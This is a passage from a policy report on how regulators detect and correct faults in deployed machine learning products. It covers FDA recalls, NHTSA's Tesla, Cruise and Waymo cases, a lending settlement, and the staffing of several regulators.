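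Upstart could leave because the law never required it to have a letter. A medical device maker can't give up its clearance and keep selling the device, so the FDA can take longer to review changes. Regulators who offer voluntary oversight need a quick way to handle changes, or they may lose the firms whose models change most.

### Updates from an outside supplier

All these arrangements assume that the company responsible for the product decides when its model changes. That may not be true of a product built on another company's language model. The supplier of a medical app's model might replace it with a version that is better on average but more likely to confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", and the app's maker might learn of the change only when patients complain.

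A contract can help if the supplier agrees to keep a fixed version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. The maker can then run the old and new versions on the same recorded conversations. The maker can also avoid the problem by running its own copy of a model with public parameters, though it then has to maintain that copy.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover a supplier's new version of a model as a planned change, but the FDA wants these plans to describe specific changes, and the device maker may not know what the supplier changed. The FDA has begun asking how to handle such updates. The maker would probably need to test more broadly than after its own retraining, since any part of the model's behaviour could be different.

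It also needs to decide what happens if the new version fails. Under an ordinary plan, the maker keeps selling the old version, but it can't do that if the supplier is about to shut that version down. An app like UpDoc could turn off the conversation and keep working, because patients can enter their readings by keypad. A product that depends entirely on the supplier's model would have to stop.

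## Watching products in use and making firms correct them

To correct a faulty product, someone has to notice a sign of trouble, work out what it means and get the firm to act. Firms can now often change the software in every car or hospital within days. Finding the fault and checking whether the change worked usually take much longer.

### Why adverse event reports suit software poorly

When US device makers learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, they must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days. They must also report any malfunction that would probably cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and such injuries to the maker. The Congressional Research Service lists this reporting among the duties that apply to devices of every risk class.

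The reporting system works fairly well for a broken infusion pump. A nurse sees that a patient got too much of a drug, and engineers can examine the pump. But if the pneumonia model misses pneumonia on an X-ray, the patient goes home and gets sicker, which looks like the ordinary course of the disease. To report the error, a doctor would have to go back to the first X-ray, see the mistake, and find out that the hospital had used the software on it.

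Even then, the mistake may not count as a malfunction. A model with a sensitivity of 90% misses one in ten ill patients when it works as its label describes. If a new scanner lowers the sensitivity to 80%, the model misses twice as many, but no single case reveals the change. Detecting it requires the rate of missed cases, which nobody can calculate from adverse event reports because they don't include the patients the software got right.

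In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 of these reports about AI devices. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them. Another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell.

Hospitals can look for missed cases themselves, but this is slow. In the clinic that screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have pneumonia, the model clears 884 people, two of them wrongly. If a radiologist rereads 100 of the cleared X-rays, chosen at random, the sample has only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the two missed cases. A quicker check is to track the share of X-rays that the model flags. A sudden change is a good reason to look more closely, though a bad flu season could also cause one.

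### What a study of recalls found

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. They counted each pairing of a recall with a device as an event, so one fault could count several times. Of these events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, 44 involved a delay or loss of function, and some of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. Many AI devices are machines with one learned component, and the fault may lie elsewhere in the machine.

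About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That share may be inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had later recalls. The study's survival estimate, which allows for this, also shows that first recalls are most frequent in the first year, with 3.4% of devices first recalled in that year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that.

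The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that more testing would have prevented some recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on the FDA's public summaries, which often leave out evidence that the agency saw. They also didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and more people can notice a fault in a popular device. That could also help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

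The recall count probably understates the number of faults. A company may fix a problem in a routine update without calling it a recall, and the study excludes such updates. A product may therefore have no recalls because it works well or because nobody has checked it.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The FDA has not done this. On 30 September 2025 it asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect changes over time, according to Covington (2025), a law firm. The comment period closed in December. In the law funding the FDA for 2026, Congress told the agency to report what new legal powers, if any, it would need to oversee performance after deployment. Neither step requires makers to measure their products' accuracy in use, though the few companies in the TEMPO pilot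 have agreed to collect such data.

### The US crash reporting order

A crash is much easier to notice than a missed diagnosis, and the car's computer often records whether the driving system was on. Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes.

The order covers both driver assistance and automated driving. A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, the company must also report crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and must report many minor crashes monthly. The 30-second rule stops a company from leaving out a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel, or the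 system switched itself off, just before it.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice that renewed the order, NHTSA expected reports on about 3,700 driver assistance crashes and 5,400 automated driving crashes a year. The reports provide a lot of information but have large gaps.

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose one company's cars have 100 crashes in a billion miles and another's have 20 in 50 million. The second company's crash rate is four times as high, but the public data make it look safer because it had fewer crashes. Commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage. It declined, saying the order is an early-warning tool not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is a reasonable defence of the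 order as a source of leads, but it doesn't help a city decide which robotaxi company to worry about.

The reports are also uneven because some cars send their maker data right after a crash, while other makers may learn of one only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A company with better monitoring can therefore report more crashes and look worse. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but it declined to require independent verification, partly because that would delay the first report.

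Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Outsiders often need these details most. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had to work from records redacted in this way for *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which he argued that Tesla's use of misleading safety statistics had exposed dangerous gaps in the agency's data.

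NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, so its crash reporting requirement does not cover a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Monthly reports in the Netherlands

After approving Tesla's FSD Supervised, the RDW required Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly, for the time being. It can respond to a report by investigating further or imposing measures on Tesla.

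The change in reporting interval matters because the fleet drives so far. In the first months, Dutch Teslas drove roughly 10 million km a month with the system. If a fault caused one serious crash every 5 million km, the first monthly report would include about two such crashes. With yearly reports, about 24 would happen before the RDW had to receive a report.

Monthly reports can still miss faults if they cover the wrong events. When a driver corrects the car just in time, there is no crash, but such corrections would show the RDW where the software is weakest. The RDW has not published what Tesla must include in its reports.

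### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, after a series of crashes at emergency scenes since January 2018. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

The agency reviewed 956 crashes, as it explains in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three groups:

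- 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe
- 145 cases of a car leaving a slippery road
- 111 cases of a car leaving the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

Drivers' misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that the misuse was foreseeable, because Autopilot encouraged confidence while doing little to check that drivers were paying attention. This sets a precedent for products that rely on human supervision, since a maker can no longer assume that a warning in the manual is enough.

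In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update. Among other changes, the update enlarged the warnings on some models, increased monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

Four months later, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a new one into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its concerns. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in how soon the old and new software began to warn them. A new setting, meant to make it clearer when Autopilot was off, was disabled by default in cars that customers already owned, and drivers who enabled it could disable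 it again, even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

The test with the covered camera is stronger evidence than the 20 crashes, because two million cars would have had some crashes even if the update had worked well, and the letter gives no crash rate for comparison. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which it would need to calculate a rate.

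### Current investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's FSD is now under investigation too. One inquiry concerns crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, when the cameras can't see properly and the software should warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it under the crash order in June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

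The agency then moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Another inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations such as running red lights. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), it began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A year later, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency began evaluating a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, for which the petitioner's evidence was three links to videos.

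### Cruise and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department, the company showed video only up to the car's first stop, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play the full video at several meetings with officials but had connection problems at some of them. Staff knew about the dragging but generally didn't point it out.

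The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Two weeks later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise had also left the dragging out of the first reports it filed with NHTSA under the crash order. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

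California could act quickly because it had issued a permit that it could suspend. NHTSA had issued no permit, and would have had to show that the cars had a safety defect before ordering a recall. But California also depended on Cruise's recording to understand what had happened. The penalties were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension did Cruise far more harm because it ended the company's driverless service in the state.

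### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake is weak evidence of how another will drive.

The school bus case began in August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions affected an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses. The software could classify a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and drive it past the bus while the red lights were still flashing. A test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed this interaction.

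The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September 2025, and the company found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The Atlanta incident also led the Austin school district to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

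Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to call the update a recall. The recall therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

The remedy soon looked incomplete. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district (Austin ISD, 2025) counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

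According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's update was meant to stop the software from driving on by mistake, but in this case the software requested help and the assistant gave the wrong answer. A regulator that checks only the software would miss errors by the remote assistants, who are also part of the product.

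In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

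These incidents show that the problem continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update. If there were 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 60%. The total count is not public, so outsiders can't tell how realistic this example is.

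Waymo has handled another fault by limiting when and where its cars drive. In April 2026 it stopped using them in some weather and on some roads where they were more likely to meet deep water at higher speeds, while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). The company loses some business under such limits, but an official can check them more easily than a retrained model, by comparing weather records with the cars' locations. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways.

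### A student lender's model

In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over the AI models it used to decide on loans. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects on different groups and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. One input to the models was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on these claims.

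A refused applicant, like a patient whose diagnosis was missed, usually can't detect the problem, because the applicant doesn't know how the model treated others. Earnest could have compared outcomes across groups at any time, so its alleged failure to test matters more than any individual refusal. In the settlement, the company agreed to test its models regularly, set up controls for them and report to the attorney general.

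Examiners can also run such tests before a scandal occurs. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had used open-source tools to look for alternatives to some card issuers' credit-scoring models, and had found potential ones that reduced differences between groups while predicting repayment about as well. This is much more active monitoring than reading a bank's own validation report, and regulators of cars and medical devices could do something similar if they had access to the models.

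### How long correction took, and who found the fault

| Case | First known event | Correction | Time taken | How the fault came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot | First of the emergency-scene crashes, January 2018 | Update from December 2023 | Almost six years, including 28 months of investigation | NHTSA saw a pattern in crashes |
| FSD in poor visibility | Fatal crash, November 2023 | Tesla began an update in June 2024 | Seven months to start work; release date unknown to NHTSA in March 2026 | Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA |
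| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | Permits suspended, then software recalled | 22 days to suspension; about five weeks to recall | Cruise knew by the next day; California heard about the dragging from another agency |
| Waymo and school buses | 22 September 2025 | Update complete by 17 November 2025 | Eight weeks, but incidents continued | Waymo's monitoring, a media report and cameras on school buses |
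| Earnest | Not public | Settlement in July 2025 | Unknown | State investigation |

The difference between eight weeks and almost six years comes mostly from how hard the faults were to prove, not from how long the software took to write. A single video can show that a driverless car passed a school bus, and there is no human driver to blame. In an Autopilot crash, the driver was legally responsible, so NHTSA had to study hundreds of crashes before it could show that the design was part of the problem. Faults in driver assistance therefore tend to take longer to establish than faults in automated driving.

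Who owns the cars also affects how easily a firm can correct a problem. Waymo can locate its own cars and take them off the road, but Tesla's cars belong to customers, who can leave a safety setting switched off.

Finding these problems depended too much on luck. Austin's school buses had cameras because the district wanted to catch human drivers, but no outside party monitors every cyclist or every patient sent home after a scan. The firms usually had the best data, and in the Cruise case the regulator struggled to get a clear account of what the firm already knew. A regulator that received data directly on a few important events, such as hard braking near pedestrians, would depend less on what a company chooses to disclose.

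### Fast updates, slow proof

In a traditional recall, owners have to bring their cars to a garage, and many never do. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days. If the remedy works, that speed prevents injuries, and regulators would be wrong to delay the update by demanding full proof that it works first.

When an update quickly reaches every car, no cars are left running the old software for comparison. The agency can only compare crashes before and after the update, while the weather, the traffic and the number of cars also change. Improvements are even harder to detect when crashes are rare. If a fault causes 10 crashes a month and an update cuts that by 30%, the agency would need about 15 months of data from before the update and 15 months from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. By then the company would probably have changed the software many more times.

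Track tests are faster, and they work well when the fault is common. NHTSA's testers only had to cover a camera to find that Autopilot's warnings began no sooner than before. Track tests work less well for rare faults. A car that wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 staged tests without a mistake.

A better approach would be to agree on how to measure success before the update goes out, as the FDA does in a PCCP, and to release the update to randomly chosen cars first. Leaving the other cars with a known fault is hard to justify for long, especially if the fault could kill someone. But companies often release updates in stages anyway, and choosing the order at random would take very little extra effort. A week or two would be too short to compare crashes, but it could be long enough to compare things that happen every day, such as how long drivers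 look away from the road before the car warns them.

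## The staff, tools and money that regulators had

A regulator can check a maker's evidence by having its own specialists look for errors, testing the product, getting more of the maker's data, or asking outsiders for help. Regulators of machine learning products have differed widely on all four.

| Regulator | Specialist staff | Own testing | Access to the maker's data | Outside help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
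| FDA | Reviewers and researchers who work on AI; device center's current headcount not public | Research on test methods, but no routine product tests | Broad before authorization; much less afterwards | Advisory committee; public comments |
| RDW (Netherlands) | In-house data experts | More than 3,000 hours on Tesla's system | Test data before approval; monthly reports afterwards | Questions from other countries' authorities |
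| NHTSA | About seven people on automated vehicles in early 2025, later four | Tests on selected cars | Crash reports; more on request in an investigation | Drivers' complaints; police and media reports |
| EASA | Experts who learned partly through joint projects | Mostly witnesses the applicant's tests | Detailed technical files | Applicants and commissioned researchers |
| US bank supervisors | Examiners with some AI training | Rare | The bank's own records; suppliers' records in some cases | Other regulators; academics |

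### The FDA's specialists and the fees that pay for them

The FDA set up its Digital Health Center of Excellence in 2020 to advise reviewers and companies on software. The center led work on the August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, in which the FDA asked manufacturers, clinicians and the public how it should judge risk, test products and monitor them. A committee of outside experts also met in November 2024 and November 2025 to advise the agency on generative AI. It can point out risks that the staff missed, but it doesn't review ordinary applications.

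The agency also has a laboratory division for imaging and software. Its researchers develop test methods, simulated patients and free software tools, and this work helps reviewers recognise poor tests. In a 2018 study, they simulated breast scans of 2,986 computer-generated women and reached the same conclusion about two scanning methods as a trial in real patients.

Companies pay for much of the FDA's review work through user fees. The current five-year agreement, which ends in September 2027, provides about $1.8 billion and commits the agency to targets for review speed.

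In February 2025 the Trump administration fired more than 1,000 FDA employees over one holiday weekend. MedTech Dive reported that the head of the device makers' trade association had heard that 230 to 240 of them worked in the device center. That would be roughly a tenth of the center's staff. The administration targeted people who had recently started their jobs and had fewer legal protections. The firings affected AI especially badly because, as Fortune (2025) noted, the agency had been adding staff in that field. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* reports that those dismissed included AI researchers who help evaluate imaging devices. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, counted 17 dismissals in the office of radiological health, which handles most AI devices.

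Within about a week, the FDA was asking many of them to return. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*, the FDA rehired two of the three people it had dismissed from its digital health office, along with reviewers of AI imaging software. An FDA employee told RAPS that industry pressure had probably caused the reversal, and that the people returning were mainly those paid from user fees.

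If that is right, the fees protected the work that companies most want done. Companies notice quickly when nobody is reviewing their applications, but they have less reason to lobby for the people who train reviewers or tell the public about recalls. Another round of cuts in April 2025 affected regulatory, administrative and communications staff.

The FDA also lost more than 4,400 employees, or about 21% of its staff, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive. The health department would not say how many still worked in the device center, and the center left the figure out of its 2025 annual report.

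The center authorized 124 new devices in 2025, about as many as in 2024, and expected to meet its review-time targets. It also issued more warning letters and recall notices than the year before. But lawyers and consultants told MedTech Dive that reviewers were explaining problems with applications in less detail. In one case, the FDA advised a company on how to analyse its AI product's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. These are anecdotes from people whose clients want easier reviews. Still, overworked reviewers could well meet their deadlines by asking fewer questions, which would not show up in the number of authorizations.

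The health department says the FDA is hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators. A former official estimates that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so someone who joined in mid-2026 may not be fully trained until 2028 or 2029.

### The Dutch authority's choice of what to test

The RDW could not test everything it approves as thoroughly as it tested Tesla's system. It grants about 50,000 type approvals a year. If each one took 3,000 hours of testing and one person could run each test, the RDW would need about 88,000 full-time testers.

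Most approvals take far less work because they cover familiar parts such as lamps and mirrors. The RDW's approach therefore makes sense as long as new learned systems remain rare. If ten carmakers apply with systems like Tesla's in the same year, the authority will have to hire more staff, test each system less or make applicants wait a long time.

Other authorities can save work by relying on the Dutch tests. But if they all do, a mistake by the RDW could spread across Europe, because no second team will have checked its work. A small authority could avoid this by testing one or two conditions that matter locally, such as icy roads in Finland.

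### Seven specialists for American roads

In early 2025 NHTSA had about seven people overseeing the safety of automated vehicles. The government's cost-cutting team then dismissed three of them, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), which summarizes a Washington Post report. NHTSA called its overall cuts "modest" (Fortune, 2025). One of the dismissed engineers said that very few people in the federal government could adequately understand the evidence for Tesla's safety, and that the number was now "almost nonexistent" (Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*).

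If each hour of testing needed one specialist, seven specialists working on nothing else could complete only about four programmes a year the size of the RDW's work on Tesla, and four specialists could complete about two. NHTSA can also use contractors and its vehicle research centre, but someone still has to decide what to test and interpret the results.

NHTSA as a whole shrank by 30%, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the agency, put the loss at 25%. In the committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*, she also said that NHTSA opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. She blamed the staff cuts for the drop, but a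 new administration may also have chosen to investigate less.

NHTSA investigated defects slowly even when it was growing. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), the transport department's inspector general found that 33 of the 35 investigations it examined had missed the agency's time targets. A preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, is supposed to take 120 days, but those in the sample from 2018 and 2019 had been open for 617 days on average. The average for 2021 was 296 days, which overstates the improvement because half of that year's investigations were still open when the auditors measured them.

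NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 to 88 people between 2016 and 2021, yet it opened slightly fewer investigations a year than before. The number of investigations is an incomplete measure of the office's work, because makers often agree to a recall before NHTSA opens one. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations. Staff also had to read the more than 75,000 complaints it received that year.

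But the auditors found problems that more investigators would not solve. Staff kept information in several unconnected systems. About 41% of the records on possible defects lacked a priority score, including some that alleged fires or fuel leaks. Without those scores, any specialists the agency hires will spend some of their time on complaints that aren't urgent. In one case, managers agreed to give a carmaker more time but didn't tell the investigator, who finished the paperwork four months after the carmaker's documents had originally been due.

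### EASA learned from the companies it regulates

EASA had no approved product to learn from when it began working on neural networks, so its experts worked alongside Daedalean's in two joint projects. According to EASA, the second project produced a 136-page report. Aviation Today (2021) reported that this project used Daedalean's traffic detection system as its example.

This let EASA's staff see how engineers collected images, trained a network and moved it to an aircraft's computer, and where each step could go wrong. AIN (2021) reported that the results went into EASA's proposed guidance on learning assurance. If EASA had written the guidance alone, it might have asked for evidence that no company could produce, or missed faults that only appear when someone builds a real system.

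However, Daedalean was also preparing to seek approval for a similar product. A company in that position has good reason to suggest tests it can pass, and may do so without meaning to mislead anyone. If its engineers have found a practical way to measure performance in haze but not in low sun, the haze test is more likely to end up in the guidance. A competitor with a different kind of sensor may then have to produce evidence that doesn't suit its product.

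The partnership also limited what EASA could share. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) includes an appendix on using graphics processors, which often run neural networks, and whether they could meet existing aviation guidance. The original 2021 version left it out for confidentiality reasons, so other companies waited more than two and a half years for an analysis that could have helped them prepare their own applications.

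EASA has since worked with Collins Aerospace on mathematical methods for proving properties of neural networks. A larger project on approving machine learning ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. If an engineer costs €130,000 a year, that budget would pay for five or six engineers for two years, which is small for research meant to apply to every area of aviation.

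The European Union's research programme paid for this work, so EASA did not need an applicant's money. The project leader, Airbus Protect, belongs to Airbus (ActuIA), so EASA still relied on an applicant's expertise. France's national measurement laboratory, which does not make aircraft, also took part.

The joint projects were probably worth the risk. EASA published most of the results, which let competitors and academics criticize them. There is no sign that it has approved a partner's product too easily, though as of September 2026 it had not named any approved product. The risk will be greater when EASA decides on a former partner's application. It could reduce that risk by giving the final review to people who did not work on the joint project, but only if it has enough specialists for two teams.

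### What auditors know about bank examiners

Audits of US bank supervisors describe training in AI but contain little about how well examiners can judge a model. In a May 2025 report, the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that financial regulators had offered courses, set up working groups and hired knowledgeable staff. Three private organisations worried that inexperienced examiners would make needless demands. In its account of the training, the GAO didn't say how many examiners could, for example, find a mistake in a bank's test of a credit model.

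The OCC's review of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023, described in the same report, gives a better indication. The examiners found that some banks had rated their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks, and that the banks provided limited information on how they looked for bias. Examiners could probably make these findings by reading the banks' records and asking questions. They would need different skills to run a model on new data and check whether it treats similar borrowers differently.

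Supervisors also have trouble hiring and keeping people with those skills. The Federal Reserve Board competes with private companies for AI expertise, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025). CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) says that the Federal Reserve's procedures for technology examinations at more than 600 community banks are out of date, and that examiners' training varies among regional Reserve Banks.

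The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises 2,772 banks, lost 20% of its staff in 2025. It went from more than 6,300 people to just over 5,000, and 17% of those remaining could retire in 2026, according to FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). The agency says it still has enough examiners for the full examinations that the law requires. But it now examines many banks less often for compliance with consumer law, and a new examiner takes three years to train.

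Many banks buy their models, so examiners may need to question the supplier. The main bank regulators can examine certain suppliers' services, but the credit union regulator can't. The GAO asked Congress in 2015, and again in 2025, to consider giving the credit union regulator that power. Credit unions typically can't afford to build AI systems. If a credit union buys a loan model and the supplier won't explain how it tested the model, the examiner can only tell the credit union to manage the risk.

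The credit union regulator's chairman replied that such a power could reduce the services on offer. The regulator's written guidance on models dates from 2016 and covers only interest rate risk. The GAO recommended broader guidance, but the regulator later concluded that advice on particular uses of AI would work better (CU Times, 2025).

The FDIC can examine technology suppliers, but it has no measurable goals for its examinations of the largest ones, so its inspector general couldn't tell whether those examinations worked.

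Supervisors also use AI in their own work. The Federal Reserve uses it to search the documents from a bank's examination. There are usually between 100 and more than 1,000 of these, and some are over 100 pages long. Search tools save examiners time, but they can't supply results for tests the bank didn't run. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission use AI to flag possible insider trading. As of December 2024, none of the regulators that the Government Accountability Office asked was using generative AI for supervision.

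### Does more capacity lead to better decisions?

Some of the worst regulatory failures happened at large, experienced agencies. The FAA has far more engineers than most regulators, yet it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes. An international panel concluded in 2019 that the agency had not known enough about the flight-control function involved to assess it independently. Separate groups at the FAA had each received only part of the information about the function, and nobody there had all of it. The function did not use machine learning, but the same problem could easily occur with a learned system whose behaviour depends on several teams' work.

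Before Republic First Bank failed in 2024, the FDIC's examiners knew that its investments had lost value, but according to the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, the agency did not take action consistent with effective supervision. More analysts would not have helped much, because the agency already had the information it needed.

Even the RDW's long tests may have missed the speeding in 30 km/h zones that a Belgian campaign group found, or the RDW may have seen it and accepted it because a driver was supervising.

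Regulators have also made good decisions without doing much testing themselves. The FDA authorized IDx-DR based on the company's own trial, and the SEC approved Nasdaq's trading model based on fixed limits and the exchange's own simulation. Both firms needed permission and had to supply evidence to get it, so a small team of reviewers could make a large company do the expensive testing.

California could suspend Cruise's permits quickly because, unlike NHTSA, it did not have to prove a defect first. NHTSA would need many more investigators to act as quickly.

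Regulators who make companies prove that their products work still need some expertise to judge the evidence. A reviewer who couldn't recognise a bad test might have cleared the radiology software that the FDA put on hold. Unless UpDoc's reviewers privately saw figures on how often the software misheard patients, they didn't ask an important question, so the company didn't have to answer it.

The approach also works less well once a product is on sale. A maker has to look for evidence to get approval, but afterwards it may lose money by finding a fault. Regulators then need their own access to data and enough staff to follow up on what they find. Without any specialists in automated driving, the Austin school district used its bus cameras to find that Waymo vehicles were illegally passing school buses.

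A regulator's main needs therefore seem to be a few specialists who can tell whether a test measures the right thing, and enough staff to handle complaints and updates, which increase as more products come into use. Cutting three of seven specialists can do more damage than cutting a hundred clerks. A large laboratory matters less if the agency can choose a few claims to test. NHTSA, for example, did not need access to Tesla's software to run its test with a covered driver camera.

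## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI

The regulators described so far mostly tested products against one stated purpose, but a general-purpose model can discuss a rash, write software and draft a contract. The FDA has gone furthest in writing about how to adapt its methods, with a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it does not address whether current law allows its ideas, according to the FDA's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later, and that the agency made policy through individual decisions in the meantime.

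The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) covers medical products built on general-purpose models, not the models themselves. It limits the term "generative AI-enabled device" to devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement about its insulin app. The department may not count UpDoc's app because a fixed formula sets the dose.

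### A grid for risk

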